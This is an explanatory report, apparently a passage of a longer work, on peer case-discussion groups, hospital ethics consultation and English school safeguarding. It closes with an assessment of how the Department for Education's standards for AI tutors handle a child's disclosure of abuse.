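| What a member brings | A patient who has stayed on her mind | A case and a question about it | A technique she has tried in class |
| What the others do | Imagine both sides while she listens | Question her, then advise | Discuss it and report on their own attempts |
| What she takes away | Other ways of seeing the patient | Options, with reasons | A plan for the coming month |
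| How the group learns whether it helped | From a follow-up, if she gives one | Only if somebody asks next time | From her report at the next meeting |

Reporting back is the most useful feature the other two could borrow from the teachers. A therapist who knows his colleagues will ask what he did on Thursday is less likely to let the day pass without acting.

### Size, leader, frequency and rules

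The Balint Society's *Starting a new Balint Group*, a British guide, recommends 8 to 10 members so that enough people come when someone is away, though 6 to 8 can manage if they are committed. Wiliam and Leahy's programme allows 8 to 14 teachers. In a group of 12, the 25 minutes for reporting back give each teacher about two minutes, enough time to describe a technique but too little to describe a difficult child.

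How often each member gets a turn depends on the group's size and how often it meets. If nine doctors meet weekly and discuss two cases each time, each can present about once a month. If they meet monthly and discuss one, each waits nine months, which is too long for most worries. The original groups met weekly, but Salinsky says time pressure has made such groups rare among established British GPs, some of whom have to make do with one weekend a year.

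Members may speak more freely when no senior colleague is there to assess them, but somebody still has to run the meeting. In a consultation group, members can take turns as chair, since the chair mostly keeps time and makes sure the presenter's question is answered. Balint leaders need training and experience in the method because they have to judge when the group is avoiding something. The Balint Society prefers two leaders, which lets one follow the case while the other watches the members. It also wants leaders to have their own supervision.

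Salinsky's rules require his trainees to keep everything said confidential, give everyone a respectful hearing, and not pry into a member's childhood or losses. The last rule separates the group from group therapy. Members may volunteer something personal. Our therapist might well mention his divorce, but his colleagues shouldn't press him about it.

### Trials of Balint groups

*Balint groups for improving the ability of doctors and medical students* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies with 3,364 participants. Thirty-nine studies came from China, and half had no control group. The reviewers could pool results from only 13 studies.

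| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Studies | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | 1.26 (0.97 to 1.56) | 5 | Control group |
| Empathy | 2.40 (1.31 to 3.49) | 6 | Control group |
| Anxiety | −0.79 (−1.39 to −0.19) | 3 | Control group |
| Emotional exhaustion | −1.62 (−3.21 to −0.03) | 3 | The same people beforehand |
| Cynicism about work | −0.90 (−1.91 to 0.10) | 3 | The same people beforehand |

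The figure for empathy is hard to believe. It would put the average participant above 99% of the control group after at most a few months of meetings. Participants rated their own empathy just after taking part in something meant to increase it, and the reviewers found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Only two of the 56 studies had a low risk of bias, both of them trials with French medical students. The empathy results of these two trials were much more consistent with each other than those of the Chinese studies.

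A randomised trial is better evidence about burnout than before-and-after scores. *Positive effect of Balint group on burnout and self-efficacy of head nurses* (Qu, Leonhart and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 80 head nurses in a Chinese hospital were randomly assigned to three months of Balint groups or to a control group. Afterwards, the two arms differed on only one burnout score, personal accomplishment, mainly because the control group's score had got worse. The Balint groups may have protected the nurses from a decline, which is a weaker result than the title suggests.

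There is even less evidence that patients get more patient-centred care. One of Salinsky's trainees told him "I am much more patient centred now", but Salinsky led the group and asked the question himself. Doctors probably value these groups and feel better for them, but we don't know whether their patients would notice a difference.

### The trial of teacher learning communities

The trial of Embedding Formative Assessment is much stronger. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, paid for it, and Speckesser and colleagues evaluated it independently. They randomly assigned 70 schools to the programme and 70 to carry on as usual with a payment of £300. Two years later they compared the exam results of 25,393 pupils aged 16. They counted all 70 programme schools, including 12 that had dropped out, so the result isn't based only on the keenest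 schools.

Pupils in the programme schools scored 0.10 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.01 to 0.21) on Attainment 8, which combines a pupil's grades in eight subjects. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and EEF counts it as two months' extra progress. Anders, Foliano and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Embedding Formative Assessment on Pupil Attainment*, estimated the effect in the same trial at 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18). Both intervals just include zero. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.20, so even with 140 schools they couldn't be sure of an effect half that size.

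When Anders and colleagues left out schools that had taken part in a similar programme, the effect was 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22). They planned this analysis after the trial began but before they had the exam results. Neither version showed a clear gain in English or maths, which complicates the result because those two subjects count double in Attainment 8. Speckesser and colleagues suggest that teachers were busy with new exam courses in both subjects.

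The programme probably helped a little. It was cheap, at about £1.20 per pupil per year, and took two hours of each teacher's time a month. But the trial tested the meetings together with the techniques and the lesson observations, so we can't attribute the benefit to the meetings alone. Anders and colleagues note that two other English schemes in which teachers learned from one another, Lesson Study and research learning communities, did not raise attainment. What the teachers discuss and whether they then try it seem to matter.

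The Education Endowment Foundation later subsidised the programme for more schools. According to its *Embedding Formative Assessment* page, 56% of teachers noted a change in their general practice after two years. The teachers reported this themselves, and the page gives no new exam results.

### How peer groups go wrong

A peer group can reinforce a member's mistake through groupthink, the tendency of a close group to protect its agreement instead of testing it. For example, a therapist might present his client's husband as a bully, and the first colleague to speak says she has known men like him. The next three agree. The therapist now has what feels like four independent opinions, but all of them rest on his account. The warning sign is that the group has become more certain without learning any new facts.

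Members can write down their views before anyone speaks. If each of eight colleagues has a 30% chance of seeing a problem, and they judge independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one will raise it (1 − 0.7⁸). If they all follow the first speaker, the chance falls to 30%. A group can also give one member the job of objecting. Wiliam and Leahy included such a "challenger", but many of the ten schools that the evaluators visited dropped the role because they thought their staff could challenge one another without it, though no one checked whether they could.

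Loyalty can lead a peer group to shield a colleague. Suppose a member mentions that he had been drinking before an afternoon clinic, and the others tell him what a hard year he has had. This kindness is part of what the group is for, so members find it difficult to notice when it is protecting him from questions he should be asked. One sign is that they reassure him before asking about the patients. Another is that nobody mentions the drinking at the next meeting.

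The remedy is to agree on the limits of confidentiality before anyone has something to hide. The University of Toronto's family medicine department, DFCM (2025), lists exceptions to confidentiality in its rules for a ten-week online group in 2026, including a risk of harm, working while impaired and abuse by a regulated professional. But it lists them only for the group's leaders and tells members to keep strict confidence. A member who hears about the drinking when the leaders don't could reasonably be unsure what to do, so the exceptions should cover everyone.

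**Discussion can drift into complaint.** One sign is that the speaker stops saying "she" and starts saying "these patients". Salinsky's trainees would move from the case to the shortage of time and the pressure to see too many people. He let them have their say and then brought them back to the patient. Wiliam and Leahy offered a "three-minutes moan" as an opening activity, but many schools dropped it because staff found it negative and unproductive. Some complaints are correct. If the surgery has too few weekday appointments, more empathy for Yvette won't fix that, and somebody should raise it with the practice manager.

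Attendance can be a problem in peer groups. In *Medical Student Balint*, Wroblewska, Cardak and Milmore (2025) report running five sessions for 11 students in Rotherham, only three of whom came to all five. In *Supporting Non-Psychiatric Trainees to Engage with Reflective Practice*, Gabre and Bradley (2025) found that trainee GPs and newly qualified doctors in Kent had much lower attendance than trainee psychiatrists. Missing a group session does more harm than missing a lecture, because members who missed the first half of a story can't follow it up and may be slower to trust people they rarely see.

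Organisers can fix the dates well ahead and get managers to release people from other work. The Balint Society advises charging for a term or more in advance, since people tend to turn up for what they have paid for. DFCM requires members to attend eight of the ten sessions. Such a rule gets people to attend, but it can't make them bring the case that really bothers them.

### What depends on knowing one another

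Some of a peer group's benefits depend on its members, but others could come from elsewhere. A stranger could suggest that Yvette was ashamed of her skin, and a booklet could describe the teachers' techniques.

Members of a peer group are equals, so each of them will have to present a case. A colleague who will be describing her own confusion about a case next month has a reason to be fair about this one, and she doesn't have to write a report on the presenter. One of Salinsky's trainees said that finding everyone felt the same built confidence. That reassurance is valuable only from someone who has treated such patients and been accountable for the result.

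Group members also work in different places. Senior staff often called the mix of subjects the real success of the teachers' groups, since a history teacher has not picked up the science department's habits. Some schools switched to single-subject groups in the second year so that teachers could adapt techniques to their own lessons, which presumably made the groups less varied.

Members of a peer group also remember earlier cases. The Balints' groups met for years partly so that members could follow the patients' progress. A colleague who has listened to our therapist for two years may recall two other husbands he disliked, and he can't leave them out of his account because she already knows about them.

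Any substitute for a peer group would need members who answer for similar work and let one another see their mistakes. They would have to be different enough to miss different things, which a panel of AI models with the same training might not be. They would also have to know a practitioner's earlier cases well enough to raise a pattern he hasn't mentioned. A newly formed group of colleagues doesn't yet meet all of these requirements.

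## Taking a case to an ethics committee

A peer group hears about a case from one of the people involved. When a patient can't speak, and his doctors and family disagree about whether to keep him alive, somebody needs to hear from all of them, and many hospitals give this job to an ethics committee.

### From Seattle to the accreditation rules

In the early 1960s a centre in Seattle offered long-term dialysis, which keeps people with kidney failure alive, but had far more patients than places. Doctors ruled out anyone medically unsuitable. A committee of seven, mostly lay people, then chose among the rest, considering such things as a candidate's job, dependants and standing in the community. After *Life* magazine described the committee's work in 1962, critics objected that its members were using their own middle-class standards to decide who deserved to live.

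The New Jersey Supreme Court gave committees a different task in 1976. Karen Ann Quinlan was permanently unconscious, and her father wanted her taken off a ventilator. The court allowed this if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of regaining awareness, which is a question about prognosis more than ethics. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of clinical ethicists' jobs and pay, describes the ruling more broadly, as directing hospitals to set up committees that could resolve hard cases before they reached a court. In 1992 the main American hospital accreditor began requiring hospitals to have a "mechanism" for dealing with moral uncertainty or conflict in patient care. It doesn't require a consultation service, but larger hospitals usually set one up.

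Research review boards examine a proposed study before it starts and can refuse to approve it, whereas a clinical ethics committee usually gives advice on a case already under way. Some Italian committees do both jobs. According to *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee*, over two-thirds of the country's committees had authority to advise on clinical cases, but most received very few requests in 2016.

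### A consultation from request to follow-up

In an invented case, a 68-year-old retired plumber has spent 12 days on a ventilator in an American intensive care unit after a brain haemorrhage. His doctors expect he will never speak or recognise anyone again. They want to stop the ventilator and keep him comfortable, but his wife wants them to carry on. A nurse who thinks they are hurting him for nothing asks for an ethics consultation.

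She doesn't need the doctors' agreement to request a consultation. For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021), Fox, Danis and colleagues surveyed a random sample of hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Every active ethics consultation service let anyone involved in a case make a request. Only 2.4% required the attending physician's permission, though 55.1% had to notify the physician first. 25.3% had to notify the patient or the person deciding for him, so the wife might learn of the consultation only after it had begun. The wife could have requested one herself, but in 56% of hospitals patients and families never do.

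At intake, a consultant finds out how soon somebody must decide and whether the problem is an ethical one. A complaint about a rude doctor, for example, belongs elsewhere. The nurse first asks whether the committee can make the doctors stop. After a short conversation, the question becomes "What would he have wanted, and may we stop if his wife objects?"

The consultants then gather the facts. In the survey, 93.2% of services often or always read the patient's record and 91.2% spoke individually with staff, but only 70.0% did so with patients or families, and 63.1% saw the patient. A service that skips the last two steps will know the staff's view best. In this case, two consultants visit the plumber and speak to everyone. They learn that the neurologist thinks the plumber has a small chance of recognising his family again, although he would still need full-time care. The other doctors had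 not told his wife this because they thought it would give her false hope.

Nobody has yet asked the plumber's wife what her husband would say. When a patient can't decide and has left no written instructions, whoever decides for him should try to choose as he would have. Families often have little evidence of what that would be. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,150 patients at a Taiwanese hospital. Only 50 had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed wishes about the end of life. The plumber's wife remembers him coming home from his brother's nursing home and saying, "Don't let me end up like Ray," but their daughter remembers him saying that Ray still enjoyed the football.

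The consultants can now name the conflict. Everyone wants to do right by the plumber, but the nurse gives most weight to sparing him treatment he would probably refuse, while his wife gives most weight to not ending his life based on one remark and an uncertain prognosis.

The consultants set out three permissible options: stop the ventilator now if his wife comes to think he would want that, continue for a limited time, or plan for long-term ventilation. They do not consider it permissible to stop over her objection while his wishes and his chances are both this unclear. They recommend continuing for ten days. The neurologist will explain beforehand which signs would count as improvement, such as squeezing a hand when asked, and everyone will meet again on the tenth day. Consultants don't always recommend a single option. On average, the services in the survey recommended one best course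 in 46.3% of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 49.6%.

One of the consultants writes all this in the patient's record, including the nurse's view and both memories of Ray, so that a doctor who comes on duty at the weekend doesn't start the argument again. American services record about 81% of their cases there, but only 52% in detail.

On the tenth day the plumber still doesn't respond. His wife agrees to stop and asks for two more days so their son can fly home. The Taiwanese team also lets families choose when to stop so they can say goodbye, and stays available to them afterwards. A consultant should also go back to the nurse, who has had to care for the plumber for 12 more days while believing it was wrong.

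### Committee, small team or single consultant

A full committee can handle the consultation itself or leave the case to a few members or one consultant. The shares in the table come from Fox and colleagues.

| | Full committee | Small team | Single consultant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of American case consultations | 21.9% | 52.5% | 25.5% |
| Speed | Slow, because many people must find a time to meet | Often within a day | Can be within the hour |
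| Breadth | Widest, and may include lay members | A few professions | One person's training and blind spots |
| Consistency | Depends on who attends | Depends on who is on duty | High, but includes the same mistakes each time |

Ethics teams can meet quickly. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes a team at the University of California's medical centre in Irvine that usually met with the treating team within 24 hours. The ethics team saw the patient only as needed, which saves time but makes it rely more on the staff's account. Major teaching hospitals, which have the most cases, use single consultants for 45.8% of them and the full committee for 5.4%. A sensible compromise is for a team to handle the case and the full committee to review it later, when members can compare it with earlier cases and nobody is waiting for an answer.

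### Moral case deliberation

Staff can also discuss a case to improve their own reasoning. In moral case deliberation, a trained facilitator leads the discussion without giving advice. *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate* describes the ten steps of one common version, the dilemma method. Sessions in that study took 90 minutes.

Suppose the nurse brings the plumber's case to such a meeting a month later. After an introduction (step 1), she presents the case (2), and the group formulates the dilemma as a choice between continuing ventilation and stopping it (3). The others question her about the facts (4), then list the values and norms of each person involved (5). The plumber's wife, for example, might value loyalty and hold the norm that you don't give up on a husband who may still improve. After the group looks for alternatives (6), each participant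 makes their own judgment and gives reasons for it (7). They then compare their judgments (8), draw a conclusion (9) and evaluate the meeting (10).

Participants each judge the case before comparing views, which guards against groupthink, as it does in a peer group. They need not reach consensus, according to *Fostering moral reflectivity in community pharmacists through moral case deliberation*, and the facilitator stays out of the substance of the case. The nurse has to say what she would do and defend it, whereas a Balint group would have spent most of the hour on how she and the wife felt.

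Kok, Zegers and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Structural Moral Case Deliberation on Burnout Symptoms, Moral Distress*, randomised intensive care teams to moral case deliberation or a control group. *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout*, a meta-analysis that summarises the trial, reports that after 21 months team climate had improved and staff felt less moral distress, the frustration or guilt of being unable to give the care they think right. Emotional exhaustion hardly changed, and staff felt slightly less accomplished.

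A newer trial had less favourable results for moral distress. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomised nine Swedish wards, five of which held monthly discussions using a similar five-step method for six months. Overall moral distress did not differ between the groups, though it was low to begin with. Staff on the discussion wards rated their ethical climate higher, but nearly half of the gap that developed came from a decline on the other wards. Only 58 people completed all three questionnaires, and everyone knew which group they were in.

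These trials measured how staff felt about their work, but the method is supposed to improve how they reason. *A two-center pilot study on the effects of clinical ethics support* offers preliminary evidence that patients on acute psychiatric wards faced less formal coercion after the wards introduced the method. This finding should be tested in a randomised trial.

### Trials of ethics consultation

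The best-known trial of ethics consultation took place in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals. In 2003 Schneiderman and colleagues reported on 551 patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values. They randomly assigned 278 to an offer of ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Mortality was the same in both groups. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group had spent nearly three fewer days in hospital and about one and a half fewer in intensive care. Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments Are Unlikely to Be Beneficial* reports that these patients also spent less time on a ventilator, 6.52 days against 8.22. Of the staff, patients and relatives asked, 87% called the consultations helpful.

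A shorter stay is a benefit only if the patient didn't want the extra days or couldn't gain from them. A consultant who wore families down would also shorten stays, so it matters that the relatives reported no feeling of coercion, as Nanavaty notes, and that mortality didn't rise. The reduction in days comes from comparing patients who died, a group the researchers could identify only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone they randomised.

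Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* covers research up to September 2018 and includes four randomised trials with 1,165 patients, all in intensive care. None directly measured the review's main outcomes, such as moral distress, patients' involvement in decisions or their quality of life. In one trial, 74.8% of patients or their representatives were satisfied with care when there was consultation, compared with 83.6% when there wasn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit. A trial with 62 patients found much more agreement about care after consultation. Cochrane rated the certainty of both findings as very low and could not tell which model of consultation works best.

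Reviewers are more confident about length of stay. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of other reviews, cites moderate- to high-quality evidence that consultation shortens intensive care stays by about 1.2 days (95% interval 0.2 to 2.3) without affecting mortality. So consultation probably shortens some stays, but we don't know whether it brings decisions closer to what patients want.

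*Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024) reports a Belgian trial of a related kind of support, in which psychologists coached doctors in ten departments for four months each. Among 6,614 patients, written orders not to intubate or resuscitate were more common with coaching (3.4%) than without (1.9%), and one-year mortality was similar. Staff ratings of the ethical climate didn't change. The researchers had wanted to study patients whom staff flagged as possibly overtreated, but there were only 83, so they analyzed the larger group as a fallback. Among the 83, patients whose doctors had coaching died sooner (hazard ratio 2.76). Stopping excessive treatment could have that effect, but 83 patients are too few to establish that the coaching was safe for people like them.

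### Objections to ethics committees

Critics question what expertise these committees have. Fox and colleagues found that only 8% of the people who perform consultations in American hospitals have a fellowship or degree in bioethics, and that 41% learned without direct supervision. Nearly half are doctors or nurses. 19.1% of hospitals formally evaluate their service, down from 28% in 2000. Fox (2016) reports concern in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that poor consultation could harm patients.

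Defenders can reply that consultants don't need to know the right answer to be useful. In the plumber's case, they helped mostly by asking his wife a question nobody had asked and finding out what the neurologist thought. Those skills can be taught and checked. But the reply covers only part of what consultants do, since a consultant who recommends a single best course is claiming more than those skills.

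Another worry is that the committee will favor the hospital's interests. The hospital employs most of the committee's members and may save money when a stay is shorter. In the Taiwanese hospital, the team's leader sometimes also acted as one of the two specialists who had to certify that a patient was terminally ill, so he could be mediating a dispute about his own prognosis. Lay members help, but they make up only 4% of American consultants. Independence from management isn't enough either. Members of Israel's legally required committees value it, but *From statutory mandate to institutional integration* cites interviews suggesting that it often just means managers take no interest in the committees. The expert councils that AI companies appoint also have a problem with independence.

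Many committees get little practice. American ethics consultation services handled an estimated 68,000 cases a year, almost twice as many as in 2000, but nearly all the growth was in large hospitals. The median service handled three cases a year, and 14% handled none. In a service with the median seven members, three cases a year and four members per case, each member would see fewer than two cases a year on average. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* reports 74 consultations in about 18 years at a 365-bed children's hospital in Ohio.

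Low numbers aren't good evidence that staff manage well on their own. The Italian professionals often believed they did, but people who have missed an ethical problem would say the same. Staff may also see a problem and not raise it. In Benoit and colleagues' trial, 44% of nurses gave fear of blaming doctors as a reason for flagging so few patients. Parents seem even less likely to ask for a consultation. When 103 respondents in *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care* said who had started their latest consultations, they named consultants 77 times, nursing staff 67 times and parents twice.

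A trained colleague on the ward may help staff bring cases to ethics consultation. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, a German survey, 41% of hospices with a trained team member had six or more consultations a year, against 23% of those without one. Hospices that care more about ethics may be more likely to train someone, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

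Requests also tend to come late, after people have taken sides. The Taiwanese hospital has required a consultation since 2013 whenever anyone asks to withdraw life support. Among neurological patients, the average wait from admission to consultation fell from 17 days in the first two years to 12 in 2018–2020, and the share of cases with conflict between family and staff fell from 59% to 40%. Lin and colleagues credit the policy, but they had no control group. The number of consultations rose every year, so later ones may have included a larger share of easy cases. The rule also can't prompt a consultation until someone proposes withdrawing life support. To start discussions earlier, a hospital could require a consultation after, say, a week on a ventilator.

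Finally, a committee can give excellent advice and a stubborn doctor or relative can still hold out against it. If the plumber's wife had refused to stop on the tenth day, the consultants could not have overruled her. The Taiwanese team also cannot override a family's decision unless the decision clearly breaches legal or ethical standards. The Seattle committee did have the power to decide, and its history is a good argument against giving committees that power again. People would also speak less freely to a body that could rule against them, and the nurse might never have asked.

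### Schools and private practice

Schools and private therapists rarely have an ethics committee. If a pupil writes something in confidence that suggests no danger, his teacher usually has no standing body to advise her on whether to tell his parents.

Low demand is part of the reason. American hospitals with fewer than 100 beds average only 1.7 case consultations a year, and a single school or practice might have a suitable case even less often. Sharing a consultation service would help. About a quarter of American hospitals with an active service share it with another hospital, and a group of schools or a local association of therapists could do the same. The members would need to respond quickly, because the therapist in the divorce case has a week and a teacher may have only until the end of the day.

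## Passing on a child's disclosure, at school and in an AI tutor

A child makes a disclosure when she tells someone about abuse, danger or an intention to harm herself. A teacher who hears one has much less choice about what to do with it than with an ordinary secret. Suppose a 12-year-old stays behind after maths, says that her mother's boyfriend hits her, and asks the teacher not to tell anyone.

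### What the teacher does

The teacher can't agree to that. Under the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), staff should never promise a child to keep a report of abuse secret. She can say that she takes this seriously, that the girl has done nothing wrong by speaking up, and that she has to tell the person at school whose job is to help. The girl should leave knowing who will hear about it and what happens next.

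The guidance gives its most detailed advice on listening in its part on sexual violence and harassment between children, but most of that advice suits any disclosure. The teacher listens without judging, reflects back what she hears in the girl's own words and asks open questions, such as when it happened. She avoids leading questions ("Was he drunk?"), though she may ask directly whether somebody has harmed her. If possible, a second member of staff should be there, preferably the designated safeguarding lead (DSL). That could be hard to arrange, because the girl chose this teacher and may stop talking if someone else walks in. Her first account may be incomplete, and trauma can affect her memory, so a muddled date is no reason to doubt her.

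Ideally the teacher writes her notes after the conversation, so that she can give the girl her full attention. Because social workers or the police may use the notes later, she records what the girl said, such as "Dean hits me when Mum's at work", and leaves out her own interpretation, such as a guess that Dean drinks.

She then tells the DSL straight away. If the girl is in immediate danger, for instance because Dean is waiting at the gate, someone should call the police first. If neither the DSL nor a deputy can be found, the teacher should consider going to another senior leader or asking the council's children's social care team for advice. She tells the DSL afterwards what she did. She shouldn't assume that a colleague who also knows has already passed it on. If the girl had accused a member of staff, the teacher would go to the headteacher, or to the chair of governors if the headteacher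 was the one accused.

### What the safeguarding lead does

The DSL's three main options are to arrange support within the school, start an assessment for "family help" (services for families whose problems have not reached the point of child protection), or refer the girl to children's social care or another statutory service.

The Children Act 1989 sets two tests for the last option. A child is "in need" under section 17 if she is disabled, or is unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable level of health or development without services. Section 47 covers more serious cases and requires the council to make enquiries when it has good grounds to suspect that someone is seriously harming a child or probably will. The council, police and local health board publish a document explaining which cases belong at which level, and the DSL should know it.

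A pupil who keeps arriving tired and hungry after her parents' separation might get family help. If a girl says that an adult in her home has hit her more than once, the school should refer her to children's social care immediately. Schools generally tell parents about a referral unless doing so would put the child at more risk. Here a call to the mother could warn Dean, so the DSL should ask the social worker before ringing her.

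A social worker should acknowledge the referral and decide on next steps within one working day. If the DSL hears nothing, she should follow up. If the girl's situation doesn't improve, the DSL should consider using the local escalation procedure to take the case to someone with more authority.

Schools may appoint deputies, who need the same training as the DSL, but she keeps the lead responsibility. She or a deputy should always be available during school hours in term time, normally in person. The Department for Education leaves cover for evenings, weekends and holidays to each school. The 2026 edition adds that schools should have robust cover when the DSL is ill or on leave, and suggests a confidential shared mailbox, which would need someone assigned to check it.

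### Why the teacher reports and the lead decides

Under the guidance, teachers pass on any concern about a child's welfare, however uncertain, and the DSL decides whether it meets the legal tests.

One reason is that no single member of staff has all the information. The girl's file may already contain a note from her PE teacher about a bruise and another from the school office about Monday absences. Each would be weak evidence alone, but with the disclosure they form a pattern that the maths teacher couldn't have seen. The arrangement also protects the girl if her teacher is reluctant to believe her. A teacher who has met Dean at parents' evening and liked him might otherwise wait for proof.

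The DSL can't take over the noticing in the same way, because she doesn't teach the girl every day. Children often struggle to put abuse into words. They may signal distress and hope that an adult reacts, or a friend of theirs may tell a teacher. Under the guidance, staff should therefore show "professional curiosity" and keep an attitude of "it could happen here". Neither is a procedure, and a teacher who misses the signs won't have anything to pass on to the DSL.

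The design's weakness is that so much depends on the DSL, who works for the school and may be overloaded or anxious about its reputation. The guidance partly allows for this, since its examples of poor practice include failing to challenge people who aren't acting. The law already bypasses the DSL in one situation. A teacher who discovers that someone appears to have carried out female genital mutilation on a girl under 18 must personally report it to the police.

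### The new duty to report sexual abuse

Parliament has now created a wider legal duty. A public inquiry into child sexual abuse, which reported in 2022, heard from many people who had told a responsible adult, but nobody had informed the authorities, often because institutions were protecting their reputations. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone in regulated activity with children in England, including teachers, healthcare professionals and many volunteers, must report child sexual abuse to the police or the council when they become aware of it.

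A person becomes aware of abuse if a child or an abuser tells them about it or they witness it. According to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a news page from the children's charity NSPCC, seeing or hearing abuse in images, videos or recordings also counts. The Act exempts some consensual activity between children and certain services where confidentiality is necessary for children's safety. People must report as soon as reasonably practicable, though they may wait up to seven days if reporting sooner would put a child's life at risk.

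Each incident needs only one report, so a teacher can still go through the DSL. But her duty ends only once she has confirmed that someone has reported the incident or soon will. At present, a DSL can decide not to refer a concern. If a DSL decided not to report sexual abuse covered by the duty, the teacher would have to report it herself.

The sanction for failing to report is referral to the body that can bar people from working with children, and to a professional regulator where there is one. The government didn't make it a crime because it feared that a criminal penalty would deter volunteers. Trying to stop somebody else from reporting will be a crime, with up to seven years in prison. The harsher penalty for obstruction seems right, since the inquiry's worst cases involved senior people who knew about abuse and protected the institution.

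The duty has not started. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Offences against Children* that the government expected the duty to begin no earlier than 12 months after that. Detailed guidance is still to come. Even once the duty begins, it wouldn't cover our pupil, because she has disclosed violence that isn't sexual.

### What the government asks of AI tutors

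The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January, asks developers to build part of this route into the AI products that pupils use. The table lists the main requirements.

| Requirement | What the product should do | What the standards don't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The DSL's contact details | Collect them during setup, confirm them before activation, make them easy to update, and send high-risk alerts to the responsible person within an agreed time | How long that is, and who answers when the DSL is off duty |
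| Disclosures | Identify those that suggest a safeguarding issue and alert "local supervisors" | Whether the supervisor is the DSL or a class teacher |
| Signs of distress | Detect them in what pupils write and in how they use the product | How many signs, or how strong, before it acts |
| Tiered responses | Range from links to support pages up to a flag to the DSL | Which sign leads to which response |
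| Emotional engagement | Report on each pupil's level and type of engagement, and notify the DSL of worrying patterns | How much engagement is worrying |
| Crisis protocol | The developer maintains and publishes one for mental health | What it has to contain |

The signs of distress include negative emotion, mentions of suicide or self-harm, references to conditions such as depression or psychosis, and phrases such as "no one will help". They also include patterns of behaviour, such as a sudden increase in requests for help, a spike in use at night, or repeatedly refusing to end a session. These patterns could reveal something that no single message would. But most of the list describes a pupil in a mental health crisis, and a frightened child who writes cheerfully about fractions would match very little of it.

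The reports on emotional engagement should tell staff what kind of information a pupil shares without quoting it. A report might say that a pupil has mentioned her family six times this month and give the length of her sessions. The DSL should hear of patterns that suggest emotional dependence on the product or a safeguarding problem. Such reports could reveal a gradual change that a busy teacher would miss. However, "six mentions of family" could mean a violent stepfather or a new puppy, and staff would have to speak to the pupil or read the conversation to find out.

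The standards also cover the product's replies. The product should always direct a distressed pupil to human help and never suggest secrecy. It must not use flattery, and it should avoid engaging pupils in conversation about emotionally sensitive subjects. The last rule is meant to stop a child from growing attached to the software, but a product that follows it strictly can't ask the open questions a teacher would ask.

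### What legal force the standards have

The education minister Olivia Bailey (2026), in *Schools*, told Parliament that the standards set out safeguards AI developers "must meet". The standards are guidance on what products "should meet to be considered safe", and they contain no penalty for a developer who ignores them.

Other laws apply whether or not a developer follows the standards. Data protection law covers pupils' personal information, and the Online Safety Act covers AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. Schools run by local authorities must carry out their functions with a view to safeguarding pupils (Long, 2026, *Safeguarding in English schools*), and independent schools have a similar obligation. Both kinds of school must also by law have regard to *Keeping children safe in education*, which refers them to an earlier version of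 the AI standards. A headteacher who bought a tutor that could not contact the DSL would therefore have to justify the purchase, although the developer might not have to justify the design.

Schools can enforce the standards by refusing to buy products that don't meet them, but only if they can tell which products those are. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples for an online guide that the university is developing with the government, because "we need to understand what these standards mean in practice". Schools would also benefit from test results, such as how many of 100 realistic disclosures a product detected.

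The new reporting duty applies to people, so it can't bind an AI tutor. It probably can bind a designated safeguarding lead (DSL) who reads a pupil's account of sexual abuse in an alert. The coming guidance should make this clear, because otherwise a DSL might argue that no person had told her about the abuse.

### A disclosure at nine in the evening

Suppose the girl says nothing to her teacher on Tuesday, and the school's AI tutor meets every standard. At 9 p.m. she is logged in to the tutor at home and types, "cant do these, dean hit me again and my hand hurts".

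The tutor should recognise that message easily, but she might well have written "can i stop now, deans home and hes in a mood" instead. That matches almost nothing on the list of signs, and many children could write it about an irritable parent. Her teacher, who has seen her flinch when a door slams, might ask what happens when Dean is in a mood. If the tutor replies that she can finish the fractions tomorrow, it has missed the cue, and nobody will receive an alert.

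Suppose she does write the first message. Under the standards, the reply has to direct her to human help, such as teachers, family, peers or crisis services. At this hour her teachers are unavailable, and her family includes Dean, so a standard message about talking to your family would be bad advice. A children's helpline would be better, along with advice to call 999 if she is in danger now. The wording also has to be "non-validating", which presumably means that the product shouldn't agree with a hopeless pupil that nobody cares. But a girl who has just reported violence needs to hear that someone takes her seriously, as a teacher would be expected to tell her under the guidance.

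The standards require the tutor to explain when it has blocked harmful content, but they don't clearly require it to tell a pupil that it has alerted the school. A teacher would tell her. If the tutor doesn't, the girl may think nobody knows, or find out when a social worker comes to the door.

Products should also have a time limit that the pupil can't bypass, after which the session ends and stays locked until a member of staff resets it. If her time runs out at 9.05, the software will shut down in the middle of her disclosure. Developers should make an exception for disclosures.

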